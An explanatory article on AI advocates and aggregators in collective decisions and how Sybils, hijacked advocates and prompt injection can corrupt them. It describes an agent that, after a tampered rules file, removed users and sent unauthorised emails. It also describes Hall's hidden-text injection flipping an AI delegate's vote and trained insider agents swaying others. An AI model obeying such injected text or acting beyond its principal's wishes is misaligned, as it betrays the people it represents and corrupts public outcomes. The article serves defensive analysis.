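# Fake participants and hijacked AI advocates in collective decisions

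## How AI combines people's preferences, and three ways to corrupt the result

AI-assisted collective decision-making uses language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to find out what many people want and combine their views into one result. The result can be anything from a paragraph that a group endorses to a yes or no. Elections and written consultations already do this, but elections record very little of what people think. Consultations can produce more text than officials have time to read, but a language model can read all of it.

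Most of these systems use one of two designs. In the first, one model, called a *single-model aggregator*, reads all participants' input and writes the collective result. In the second, each participant, called a *principal*, has an *AI advocate*, an AI agent that speaks, ranks or votes for them. Both designs need an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns individual votes, rankings or texts into one outcome.

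Either way, software turns what a person thinks into what gets counted. Someone who dislikes the likely outcome can therefore try to change it by attacking the software or adding fake participants, without changing anyone's mind. Following one view through the process shows where this can happen. Suppose a town proposes to close a shopping street to cars, and a shopkeeper there opposes the plan because she depends on deliveries.

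### One model reads every text

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group can agree on. The shopkeeper types a short paragraph with her position and reasons, and the others in her group do the same. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts many candidate statements with different wordings and compromises. A second model, trained on feedback from earlier participants, uses each person's paragraph to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. The system uses these predictions to rank the candidates for each member, and a voting method picks a winner from the rankings. The group sees the winning statement or a few of the leading ones. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces revised statements.

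The system uses her paragraph both to write the drafts and to fill in a ballot for her. The Habermas Machine uses two models, but it belongs with the single-model aggregators because everyone's input passes through the same pair under one operator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. This is good evidence about mediation among real people in a study, but not about what happens when some of the paragraphs come from fake participants.

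Consult, a tool that the UK government built for public consultations, only sorts responses and leaves the conclusions to officials. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, published the steps in May 2025. A model first labels the shopkeeper's answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It uses these labels to group answers into batches, extracts topics from each batch, then merges duplicate topics and rewords them so that they don't take a side. Finally, it matches each answer to the topics it covers. Officials can add, edit or remove topics before the matching starts. Afterwards, they see a dashboard with the number of answers under each topic, where the shopkeeper's objection is counted under one like "access for deliveries".

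The matching works about as well as human matching. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) used a consultation on disability and health benefits. Reviewers checked Consult's labels on 70,738 answers and left 73% of them unchanged. When pairs of reviewers independently checked the same 17,000 answers, they agreed on 65%. Reviewers started from Consult's labels rather than a blank form, which probably raised both figures. A high score means that the labels fit the text, but it doesn't help identify who wrote the text.

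The UK government says it has already used Consult in 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and it plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz on the worry that people will flood such a process with responses. Schmitz's remedy is to "get every citizen to say one thing", which is hard to enforce without some check on identity.

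### One advocate for each person

Habermolt is a public website where AI advocates deliberate while the people they represent are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) reported in *HABERMOLT* that the site had 140 deliberations and 159 agents by May 2026.

There the shopkeeper's advocate would first interview her about her views and save what seems worth keeping in a memory, a plain text document that she can read and edit and that carries over between deliberations. At an interval she chooses, the advocate checks the open deliberations and joins those for which the memory seems sufficient, writing a short opinion in her name without consulting her at the time. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, after it interviews her on that topic.

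The advocate can see every other opinion in the deliberation. If the pool of candidate statements is missing an important position, the advocate may write a statement for it. Every advocate then ranks the whole pool from best to worst, and the platform picks the winner from these rankings by the Schulze method. The Habermas Machine can also use this method for its predicted rankings.

That method first compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every rival wins outright. Sometimes no candidate does, because the victories form a circle. For example, if 100 advocates rank three statements, 38 might rank them A-B-C, 30 B-C-A, and 32 C-A-B. A then beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 62 to 38. To break the circle, the method looks at chains of victories and scores each chain by the smallest winning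 vote count in it. The chain from A to C through B scores 68, and C's direct victory over A scores 62, so A places above C. A also places above B, because A's direct victory over B scores 70 and the chain from B to A through C scores 62. A therefore wins. With only two options, no circle can arise, and the method is a simple majority vote.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists more than 200 organisations that use the method and proves that it resists attempts to shift the result by nominating clones, or near-copies of an option. This protects a deliberation against duplicate statements but not against duplicate voters, because the method counts every ballot.

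Habermolt has no rounds and no automatic closing time, so any winner is provisional. When a new statement comes in late, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until an advocate's next scheduled run moves it up or down. If a principal edits an opinion or a ranking, the platform recounts.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations, using two language models to judge which statement best represented each advocate's position. Habermolt's ranking procedure produced the most representative statements, which beat a single model's in 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's. The judges differed widely and neither is a principal, so this is only weak evidence that the advocate design is worth its added complexity.

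### Sybils, hijacked advocates and injected text

A *Sybil* is a fake or duplicate participant controlled by someone who already has a voice or has no right to one. A supporter of the street closure who registers a second advocate has created a Sybil, and so has a property developer from another city who registers a hundred. In a consultation, the equivalent is a forged letter. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the name to "the forging of multiple identities" in computer networks. It distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name or credential that party uses. Networks often give the same task to several machines so that one bad machine cannot spoil the result, but this precaution fails if the machines are really one machine under several names.

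A majority vote also assumes that each identity belongs to a different entity. Douceur proved that unless a central authority vouches for this, a Sybil attack is always possible, except under conditions on resources and coordination that no large system meets in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI agents, where one party appears as many seemingly independent ones. Incubator for AI ran a separate check on answers that had come in through a third-party campaign, but a thousand people answering the same campaign's call are not a Sybil attack, because each is a separate person.

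A *hijacked advocate* represents a real person who is entitled to vote, but an outsider has caused it to act against that person's wishes. The shopkeeper is genuine and properly registered, but her advocate votes to close the street. Identity checks do not catch this because her identity is valid. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone other than the owner changed an outside file that an agent consulted for its rules. The agent then removed users from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. The test did not involve a vote, but the same mechanism would work on a voting advocate.

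*Prompt injection* is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C explains the weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database keeps commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts how it continues, with no firm boundary between the operator's instructions and a stranger's text. In one of the article's examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that gets the recruiter's model to approve the application. This injection is *indirect* because the applicant puts the line in a document instead of typing it to the model. David C doubts the problem will ever be completely fixed, and recommends treating a model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse.

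The three attacks overlap. Sybils corrupt the list of voters, and hijacking breaks the link between a voter and a vote. Injection works through the text a model reads, so it is one of several ways to hijack an advocate (tampering with its stored memory would be another). It can also target a single-model aggregator, which has no advocates. A Sybil's written opinion can carry an injection as well. Habermolt's advocates can read each other's opinions, so text from one participant may reach the models that act for everybody else. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI agents that represent citizens, also warns that once such agents interact with each other or with a decision procedure, their behaviour can depend on whatever input they receive.

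### Honest misreadings and deliberate exaggeration

An advocate can also misrepresent its principal without any attacker involved. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what a principal meant and how the agent interpreted the words the specification-execution gap. Habermolt offers some evidence that this gap is common. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that advocates wrote on their own began with the same phrase, even though nearly all of those advocates had a substantial memory of their principal. Across the platform, opinions written from memory alone were more similar to each other than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical direction of meaning). Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's own default view of a topic influences what advocates write. Only 33 of the opinions came from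 topic interviews, and similar wording does not prove that the advocates voted wrongly, but it is what one would expect if they sometimes did.

Principals rarely intervene. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an advocate on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. This matters for detecting attacks because a principal who never checks on their advocate cannot report that it was hijacked.

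The principal can also corrupt the result by exaggerating, which means telling the advocate something stronger than the truth to pull the result further their way. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, name both exaggeration and sending in several agents as ways to game their platform. Sending several agents adds votes with no person behind them, whereas someone who exaggerates still has only one advocate, which is doing what its principal asked. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats exaggeration as a game in which people choose what to reveal to the AI that represents them.

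How much a participant gains by exaggerating depends on the aggregation rule. In a yes-or-no vote, a furious no counts the same as a mild one, so the shopkeeper gains nothing by exaggerating. If a model writes a compromise from everyone's texts, she may well gain, because making one position more extreme shifts the midpoint towards it.

### A vote among 1,000 residents

Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, each with one advocate that votes as the resident wishes. On the street closure, 550 residents are against and 450 are for. The proposal needs a simple majority to pass, and a tie keeps the *status quo*, the outcome that stands if no proposal passes. The *margin*, the number of votes by which the winning option leads, is 100. An attacker wants the proposal to pass.

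| Attack | Number needed | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 450 | 550 |
| Sybils that vote for the proposal | 101 | 551 | 550 |
| Hijacked opponents | 51 | 501 | 499 |
| Silenced opponents | 101 | 450 | 449 |

A Sybil adds one vote for the proposal without changing the 550 votes against it, so it closes the gap by one. Silencing an opponent's advocate, so that it casts no vote, also closes the gap by one. Hijacking an opponent's advocate closes it by two, because it removes a vote against the proposal and adds one for it. An attacker therefore needs 101 Sybils to pass the proposal, but only 51 hijackings. An attacker can also mix methods. With *s* Sybils, *q* silenced opponents and *h* hijacked ones, the proposal passes once *s* + *q* + 2*h* exceeds 100. For example, 30 hijackings and 41 Sybils would be enough.

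These numbers depend on the margin, and the size of the town matters only if it changes the margin. If the residents had split 505 to 495, adding 11 Sybils or hijacking 6 opponents' advocates would have been enough.

Hijacking looks less efficient when the attacker cannot tell who opposes the proposal, because 45% of the advocates were going to vote for it anyway and hijacking them is wasted effort. To catch 51 opponents at random, the attacker needs about 51 ÷ 0.55, or 93 advocates. Hijacking 93 gives only slightly better than even odds of catching enough opponents, and a 95% chance requires roughly 107. Silencing advocates at random is close to useless because it removes supporters almost as fast as opponents. Even silencing the entire town would produce a tie at zero, which keeps the street open to cars.

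These are minimums for an attacker who knows the count. An attacker who has to guess the margin in advance would want extra votes. On a platform like Habermolt, which shows the current rankings and has no fixed closing time, an attacker could instead add votes until the result changed.

Honest error can have the same effect as an attack. If the advocates misread one opponent in ten as a supporter, and made no mistakes in the other direction, the proposal would pass by 505 to 495. Equal error rates on both sides do less damage. At 5% each, the proposal would still fail by 545 to 455, but hijacking the advocates of 46 opponents would be enough to reverse the result, compared with 51 without the errors.

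Injected text does not fit into the table, because the number of texts need not match the number of votes. A single text could flip the result if 51 opposing advocates read and followed it. If one model reads all 1,000 submissions and writes the conclusion itself, a successful injection can make it report that the town is in favour, whatever the margin, even though the input still contains all 550 objections.

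## Estimating the threat from fake participants

In the street-closure example, 101 Sybils were enough to reverse a vote among 1,000 residents. Real campaigns can be much larger. The UK government concluded that bots had sent three of every four responses to its 2023 public consultation on tobacco and vaping. Nobody has documented anything similar on a platform of AI advocates, so an estimate of the threat has to start from ordinary consultations, where companies have been faking public support for years.

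### Automated responses to a British consultation

The consultation covered a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, and restrictions on vapes, including a ban on disposable ones. It ran for eight weeks and drew 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed 90,835 of them to bots and analysed the other 27,921.

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) lists the signs that officials relied on to identify fraudulent responses. The data in these responses did not fit the path a person takes when filling in the form by hand. Many responses were copies of each other, and they arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses. The mismatch with the form is probably the best evidence, because someone clicking through a form can't easily submit a set of answers that it doesn't allow.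 People in one office can share an IP address, and people who agree with each other can tick the same boxes.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more details through a freedom of information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news article about their study, the flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, although the form had 27 spaces for written comments. All but two answered just three questions. Nearly all of these opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes and listed social media as where the respondent had heard about the consultation.

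If the department had counted everything, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported them.

These percentages also show how many bots the officials could have missed and still reported the right majority. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported the restrictions and 5,700 did not, a margin of roughly 16,500. There were more than five times that many bots, so the officials had to catch at least 82% of them. If the campaign had been twice as large, they would have had to catch 91%.

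The department caught enough of them, and the ban went ahead. Even if the count had shown the wrong majority, ministers might still have gone ahead, because a consultation only informs them and they can decide against the larger side. A system that turns votes directly into a decision lacks this safeguard.

### Bots, but not necessarily AI

Much of the press coverage described the British case as an AI attack. *The Guardian* and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* both referred to AI bots. As Bot Mutiny points out, the study refers to "bots" and automated responses but does not say what technology produced them. The government's account and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also do not use the word "AI".

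The difference matters when using the case to estimate a threat. The flagged responses had no written answers, so a language model would have had nothing to write. (IBTimes UK mentions heavily duplicated wording, which seems to conflict with this.) A short script could have ticked the same boxes 90,000 times. The case therefore shows what an attacker could do without a language model, and how well simple screening works against an attacker who makes little effort to hide.

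The accuracy of the screening is harder to judge. Maani and Gilmore first asked for all the responses, and the department refused because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request, citing legal exemptions for the metadata and demographic data. It eventually released a summary table and a file with the content of the responses, but not the traffic data on which the classification partly rests. The researchers could see that a huge number of responses were sparse and nearly identical, but they could not independently rule out that some came from real people who had followed a link and answered only the question they cared about.

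Conversely, some of the 27,921 responses that passed could have come from better-disguised bots, and their number cannot be inferred from a count of detected fakes.

Nobody knows who sent the bots, either. Maani and Gilmore say that the scale and uniform direction suggest a coordinated campaign, and that it resembles earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. One of their examples is the British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Real people can send campaign responses, though, so this figure is evidence of organisation but not necessarily of fraud.

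The 2023 form included a mandatory question about links to the tobacco industry. When deciding on policy, the department set aside the views in the 307 responses that disclosed such links. The form did not ask about links to the vaping industry. A question like this is easy to add and helps in interpreting honest responses, but it cannot identify people who lie about their links.

### Comments in other people's names

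The British bots had no identities worth mentioning. In a Californian case from 2025, the comments carried the names of real people.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of three neighbouring counties, including Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

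The *Los Angeles Times* investigated the campaign against the rules the following February, and GovTech reprinted the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Public records showed, and district staff corroborated, that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, which describes its product as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

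The volume of comments made the district suspicious, so its cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the people named as senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, later described this in the Los Angeles Times as a majority of respondents denying the comments, which is accurate but refers to only three people.

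The district said, correctly, that it had too few replies to reach a conclusion. The five replies were not a random sample of the senders, because people chose whether to reply. Even if they had been, three denials would be compatible with a forged share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Contacting participants can be a good way to audit a result, but it takes many more than five replies.

CiviClick's chief executive explained the volume by saying that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If every message were genuine, about 4% of those people would have responded, which is not an absurd rate. The messages could also be a mixture, with thousands from real opponents and thousands sent in the names of people who were never asked. The three denials are serious evidence that some forgery took place, but they are almost no help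 in estimating how much.

The role of AI is just as unclear. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing custom letters instead of identical form letters, but it did not respond when reporters asked how the campaign had used this feature. GovTech's headline calls the comments AI-generated, which is a stronger claim than the investigation in the article supports.

A similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area involves fewer comments but better evidence of forgery. Nichols cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation into dozens of comments sent through another platform, Speak4, to weaken and delay clean air rules. Ten residents said they had not sent the emails that bore their names. Nichols also mentions a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina, where some constituents told elected officials they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

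Designers can learn from these cases that checking whether a participant exists is not enough. The people were real and lived in the right places, but the regulators lacked evidence that each person had agreed to the message.

### Did the comments change the vote?

Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the South Coast board, since an agenda item normally attracts only a handful of comments. This makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the board would otherwise have passed the rules. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on the question.

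The board had other reasons to vote no. The news organisation CalMatters (2025), reporting at the time, attributed the decision mostly to worries about affordability. More than 200 people testified at the hearing, and the district had received over 30,000 written comments, so several thousand probably did not come through CiviClick. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules.

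People close to the decision explained it in ways that suited their own side. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) blamed disinformation from the gas industry. Orange County's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a press release from within the board, credited more than 250 people who "spoke out" against the rules. That number is probably too high, because the *Los Angeles Times* counted about 250 participants in the meeting, some of whom supported the rules.

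The rules failed 7–5, so they would have passed if two members had switched their votes. Showing that the comments decided the outcome would require evidence that at least two of the seven would have voted differently without them. None of these accounts provides that evidence. Nichols wrote that the flood of comments "seemingly worked", which is a fair guess based only on the order of events.

This uncertainty comes partly from the procedure. The board weighed the comments informally, alongside testimony and legal advice, so nobody can rerun its decision without 20,000 of the emails. In a vote with a fixed aggregation rule, an investigator who knows which ballots are fake can delete them and count again. Such a vote is easier to corrupt, because every fake ballot has a definite effect, but the damage is easier to measure and undo.

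### What language models change

A language model can give each fake participant its own wording, background and reasons at very little cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes what happens when an attacker combines many such participants into a swarm, a group of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to the reactions they get and need little human supervision. Older bot networks mostly repeated a message, whereas members of a swarm could spend months building ordinary-looking histories before they all take the same side on one question. The paper warns about where existing capabilities could lead and does not report a swarm that changed a public decision.

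Surveys provide more direct evidence. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that fills in questionnaires. The agent takes on a persona with a given age, education and other traits, remembers its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and adjusts its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions designed to expose respondents who aren't reading or aren't human.

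Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses per poll, at around five cents each, would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were enough because the polls were close. At the same price, the roughly 16,500 responses needed to reverse the majority in the British consultation would cost about $830.

The experiment shows that an agent can pass these checks, but not how many agents are already answering surveys. Paid survey panels also have some protection that open consultations lack, since an attacker must first get accounts with the panel. But online consultations should assume that they can no longer tell people from programs by the content of their answers.

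### Which warning signs still help

Repeated wording is still a good sign of a lazy fake campaign, but its absence is now only weak evidence that responses are real. In a dispute over a European Union consultation on taxing nicotine products, a commentator in a *Politico* newsletter suggested that the European Commission should disregard the results. Journalists at Clearing the Air, a website about harm reduction, used language models to analyse the responses and found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. An article in The Critic, a British magazine, sides with the vapers and considers the bot claim debunked. That conclusion is too strong, because an attacker with a language model could have avoided both signs. Still, the accusers needed positive evidence, and real people would also be expected to vary their wording.

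False accusations matter because discarding a genuine response affects the count in the same way as preventing that person from voting. An organiser who dislikes the result could also use a vague suspicion of bots as an excuse to ignore it. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from an anti-smoking campaign group, describes manufacturers mobilising their networks of consumers. If those consumers are real and each agreed to take part, they are not Sybils, even if an AI drafted their entire responses.

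Similar wording is also a weak sign of fake participants because honest AI advocates produce it too, as they did on Habermolt. A filter that removed near-copies there would remove real principals.

Traffic data is a more reliable sign of fake responses because it records how responses arrive, not what they contain. A language model does not give an attacker more IP addresses, so anyone who wants thousands still has to rent or hijack them. Timing is easier to disguise. The British bots were detected partly because their responses arrived in rapid succession, but they had eight weeks in which to spread them out. Genuine responses arrived at an average of one every three minutes. An attacker who wanted only to reverse the majority could have sent one every five minutes, day and night, and stayed below the genuine rate.

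The check on the path through the form also becomes weaker. It catches a script that sends data straight to the server, but an AI agent that operates a web browser sees the same pages as a person and clicks through them in the same order, so its answers fit the form.

Fake participants must mostly agree on the question the attacker wants to win, and hiding this pattern takes more of them. They can differ in age, style and opinions on everything else without weakening the attack, but each one that votes the other way as camouflage cancels out one of the attacker's own votes. In the street-closure example, an attacker who lets a fifth of the Sybils vote against the proposal needs about 167 of them instead of 101. The added expense is hardly prohibitive when each Sybil costs a few cents. Members of a genuine majority also agree with each other, so this pattern can justify a closer look at a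 group of accounts but not their removal.

Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening for future consultations, such as limiting responses per IP address and using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They expect these measures to make attacks harder without removing the incentive to attack. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Identity checks involve the same trade-off.

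### Many agents per person

On a platform for AI agents, every participant is a program, so signs that distinguish people from programs are not useful. The number of people behind the agents matters instead.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, gives an idea of how far the number of accounts can exceed the number of people behind them. The site advertised about 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The security firm Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), found that the site had left its database open to outsiders and that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The number of people could be lower still, because one person may have opened several owner accounts.

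Extra agents only count as Sybils where each person is supposed to have one voice. Moltbook never promised one agent per person, so somebody who runs 88 agents there to see what they post is not attacking anything or taking anything away from anyone. The same 88 agents would become a Sybil attack if somebody polled the site and presented the result as the opinion of 1.5 million independent participants.

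Habermolt gives each agent a ballot, and Low and Duys acknowledge that one person could send several agents. If a newcomer added 88 agents to the platform's 159, those agents would make up more than a third of the total. The interview in which an advocate learns its principal's views would do little to prevent this, because a second language model could answer the questions as the principal.

No confirmed Sybil attack on Habermolt or a comparable platform is known, but this is weak reassurance. These platforms are small and decide little of importance, so few people have a reason to attack them, and an attack with varied opinions, spread out over time, might go unnoticed. The British consultation, where bots outnumbered valid respondents by 3.25 to 1, is a better guide to what happens when money depends on the result. The same ratio in the town of 1,000 would mean 3,250 Sybils, about 32 times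 as many as the attacker needs and enough to defeat even a unanimous vote by the real residents.

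## Estimating the threat from hijacked advocates

Each Sybil has to register and adds only one vote. Hijacking advocates requires no new accounts, and in the street-closure example 51 hijackings among the opponents were enough. One attack may hijack several advocates, because many of them read the same texts and run on the same models. The size of the threat therefore depends on how many advocates one attack can reach and how well current models resist it.

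### Where outsiders can reach an advocate

The shopkeeper's advocate reads the proposal, consults its memory of her and may search the web. On some platforms it also reads what other advocates write. Any of these sources can contain an injection. The company that supplies the model has a different kind of access, since it shapes how the model responds to everything it reads.

| Entry point | Who can change it | Advocates that one change can reach |
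|---|---|---|
| Proposal text | Whoever drafts or amends the proposal | All |
| Web pages | The owner of a page, and sometimes anyone who can post there | Those that visit the page |
| Stored memory | The principal, the platform, or an intruder in either one's account | Usually one |
| Messages from other advocates | Any participant, including a Sybil | Those that read the message |
| The model and any shared instructions | The supplier, the platform, or an intruder at either | All that use them |

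The proposal is the most attractive target because every advocate has to read it. One person drafts the street-closure proposal, 1,000 advocates read it, and the drafter usually wants it to pass. A shared text also helps defenders, because if it is public and fixed before voting starts, one careful reader can inspect it for the whole town. Inspection is harder on Habermolt, where anyone with an account can add new statements at any time.

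A campaign group with a website about the street closure can reach every advocate that visits it. Advocates that run on the same model and face the same question will probably run similar searches, so many of them may read the same few pages. The group can also change a page during the vote and then change it back. Unless the platform keeps copies, nobody can later find out what the advocates read.

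A change to the shopkeeper's stored memory normally affects only her advocate, but it lasts. On Habermolt, a false line about her views could shape her votes in one deliberation after another until she notices it. An outsider could plant that line by getting into her account or by getting the advocate to save something false it read elsewhere. One intruder could reach everybody's memory if the platform left its database open, as Moltbook did.

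Text injected into a message between advocates may spread beyond the message's first recipients. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that injected text could spread between agents built on the models of that time, through messages and stored memory.

The supplier can affect every advocate that runs on its model, and the platform can do nearly as much if it gives all advocates the same instructions. Either could move votes without meaning to, for example through a routine update that shifts thousands of advocates slightly in one direction.

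### Hall's two experiments

The best-known test of an attack through the proposal text comes from shareholder voting. Shareholders vote every year on a company's directors and on proposals, some of them submitted by other shareholders. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every proposal, so many pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control over 90% of the proxy advice market.

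Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes how the political scientist Andrew Hall built AI delegates and then attacked them. One was a personal advocate that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Hall worked with the model to write principles for it to follow: a preference for transparency, scepticism of concentrated power, and a dislike of proposals that replace evidence with ideology.

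Hall tested the advocate on a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, at a time of controversy over the use of the company's technology in conflict zones. The case is hard because the principles conflict. The proposal asks for more transparency, but someone with Hall's views could also find it ideological. The advocate recommended voting against it, on the grounds that the human rights language concealed a contested political question outside the company's remit. Hall agreed with the recommendation and the reasoning.

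Hall then added text to the proposal that the model could read but people looking at the page could not see. The text combined an instruction to vote in favour with invented claims about who supported the proposal. The advocate now recommended voting in favour.

Hall thinks the invented claims made the advocate switch, and advises builders to make advocates discount statements about who backs a proposal. The advice is sensible, but the experiment cannot confirm the explanation, because the hidden text contained both the claims and a command. Hall would have needed to test each separately. The cause matters for building a defence, because software can look for hidden characters and for commands addressed to a model, but a false claim of support is ordinary campaign material, and a filter can remove it only if it has information showing that the claim is false.

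Hall's other system imitated ISS. It ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on the firm's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executives' pay to performance. Hall gave it 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years, and it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Reaching that rate took some work on the instructions, and small changes in wording, such as more emphasis on long-term shareholder value or on accountability to other stakeholders, changed the rate noticeably. It might therefore be lower on proposals that Hall had not used while adjusting the instructions.

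Hall tested this system with visible changes to the proposals, since a real shareholder might not risk hidden text. Various reworded proposals swayed a model without the ISS instructions, but the ISS-style adviser was much harder to sway. Its detailed principles seem to have given it some protection.

The exception was a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed it, and the adviser initially did too, because it found that the request went beyond overseeing the company into running it. Hall added a section with supposed criteria for judging the proposal and claims that large investors cared about the subject and had publicly backed such measures. The adviser then supported the proposal. Hall concedes that the extra section would look out of place, because shareholder proposals follow a regular format. If a human still reads the proposal,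 they would probably notice it.

These two reversals show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Hall alone chose the proposals, ran the tests and judged the results, and gives no count of failed attempts. He also says that advanced models often detect hidden text and object to it. But Hall is not a security specialist, and he needed only about ten minutes to reverse the personal advocate's recommendation. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones might resist the same texts.

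### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Hall built these systems after learning that JPMorgan, one of the world's largest investors, was about to use something similar. In January 2026, the bank's asset-management unit cut ties with proxy advisers and turned to an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. According to *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, the bank would use the platform to manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual company meetings.

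Hall describes this as AI voting for $7 trillion in client assets. The January reports, as summarised in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), suggest a more modest role, in which Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers. It also covers only US companies, so the shares in question are probably worth less than $7 trillion. An injected text would have to change the recommendation, and a portfolio manager would then have to accept it. How much protection the manager's review offers depends on whether the manager reads the proposal or only the recommendation.

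Proxy IQ serves one investor, JPMorgan, which votes on behalf of many clients, rather than advocating for one person. One reversed recommendation could therefore move all the shares that JPMorgan votes on that proposal. Fortune (2026) published the argument that the bank has become a gatekeeper itself after attacking the proxy advisers as gatekeepers. The old advisers had this kind of influence too. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS, one of those advisers, might swing a vote by 20 percentage points. Hall worries that a few AI systems could end up with most of the market. A campaigner would then only have to find out what sways three models instead of persuading millions of shareholders.

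Companies have already begun to think about AI readers. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (July 2026) advises them to consider how AI will interpret their disclosures. This is fine if it means writing clearly. But a company that tests ten versions of a text and publishes the one that models rate highest has started to do what Hall did to the Disney proposal, even if every sentence is true.

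JPMorgan had released hardly any details of Proxy IQ's design when Hall wrote, and nobody seems to have published a test of it since. Most of what outsiders know about it still comes from the reports of January 2026. There is no publicly known case of injected text changing a real shareholder vote, though an attack using text hidden from human readers might well go unnoticed.

### How one agent sways the others

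A hijacked advocate can influence more than its own vote if other advocates read what it writes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which groups of AI agents discuss exam questions. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, placed one agent in such a group to argue confidently for wrong answers, using only misleading arguments and no injected commands. The group's accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help.

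*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much stronger attack. Three honest agents and one insider each answered a difficult multiple-choice question, then read each other's arguments and reconsidered over three rounds. The researchers scored only the honest agents' final answers, so the insider's vote could not affect the result. The honest agents got 69% of the answers right without an insider and 25% with one.

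Most of this difference comes from training. An insider without special training lowered accuracy only to 61%, and a version of the method from Kraidia and colleagues lowered it to 56%. The trained insider had learned from about 3,000 recorded debates how the honest agents tended to respond, and the researchers refined it in about 3,000 more. It also knew the honest agents' instructions. An outsider would need to obtain a closed group's records to do this, but a platform that publishes its deliberations makes much of the material public.

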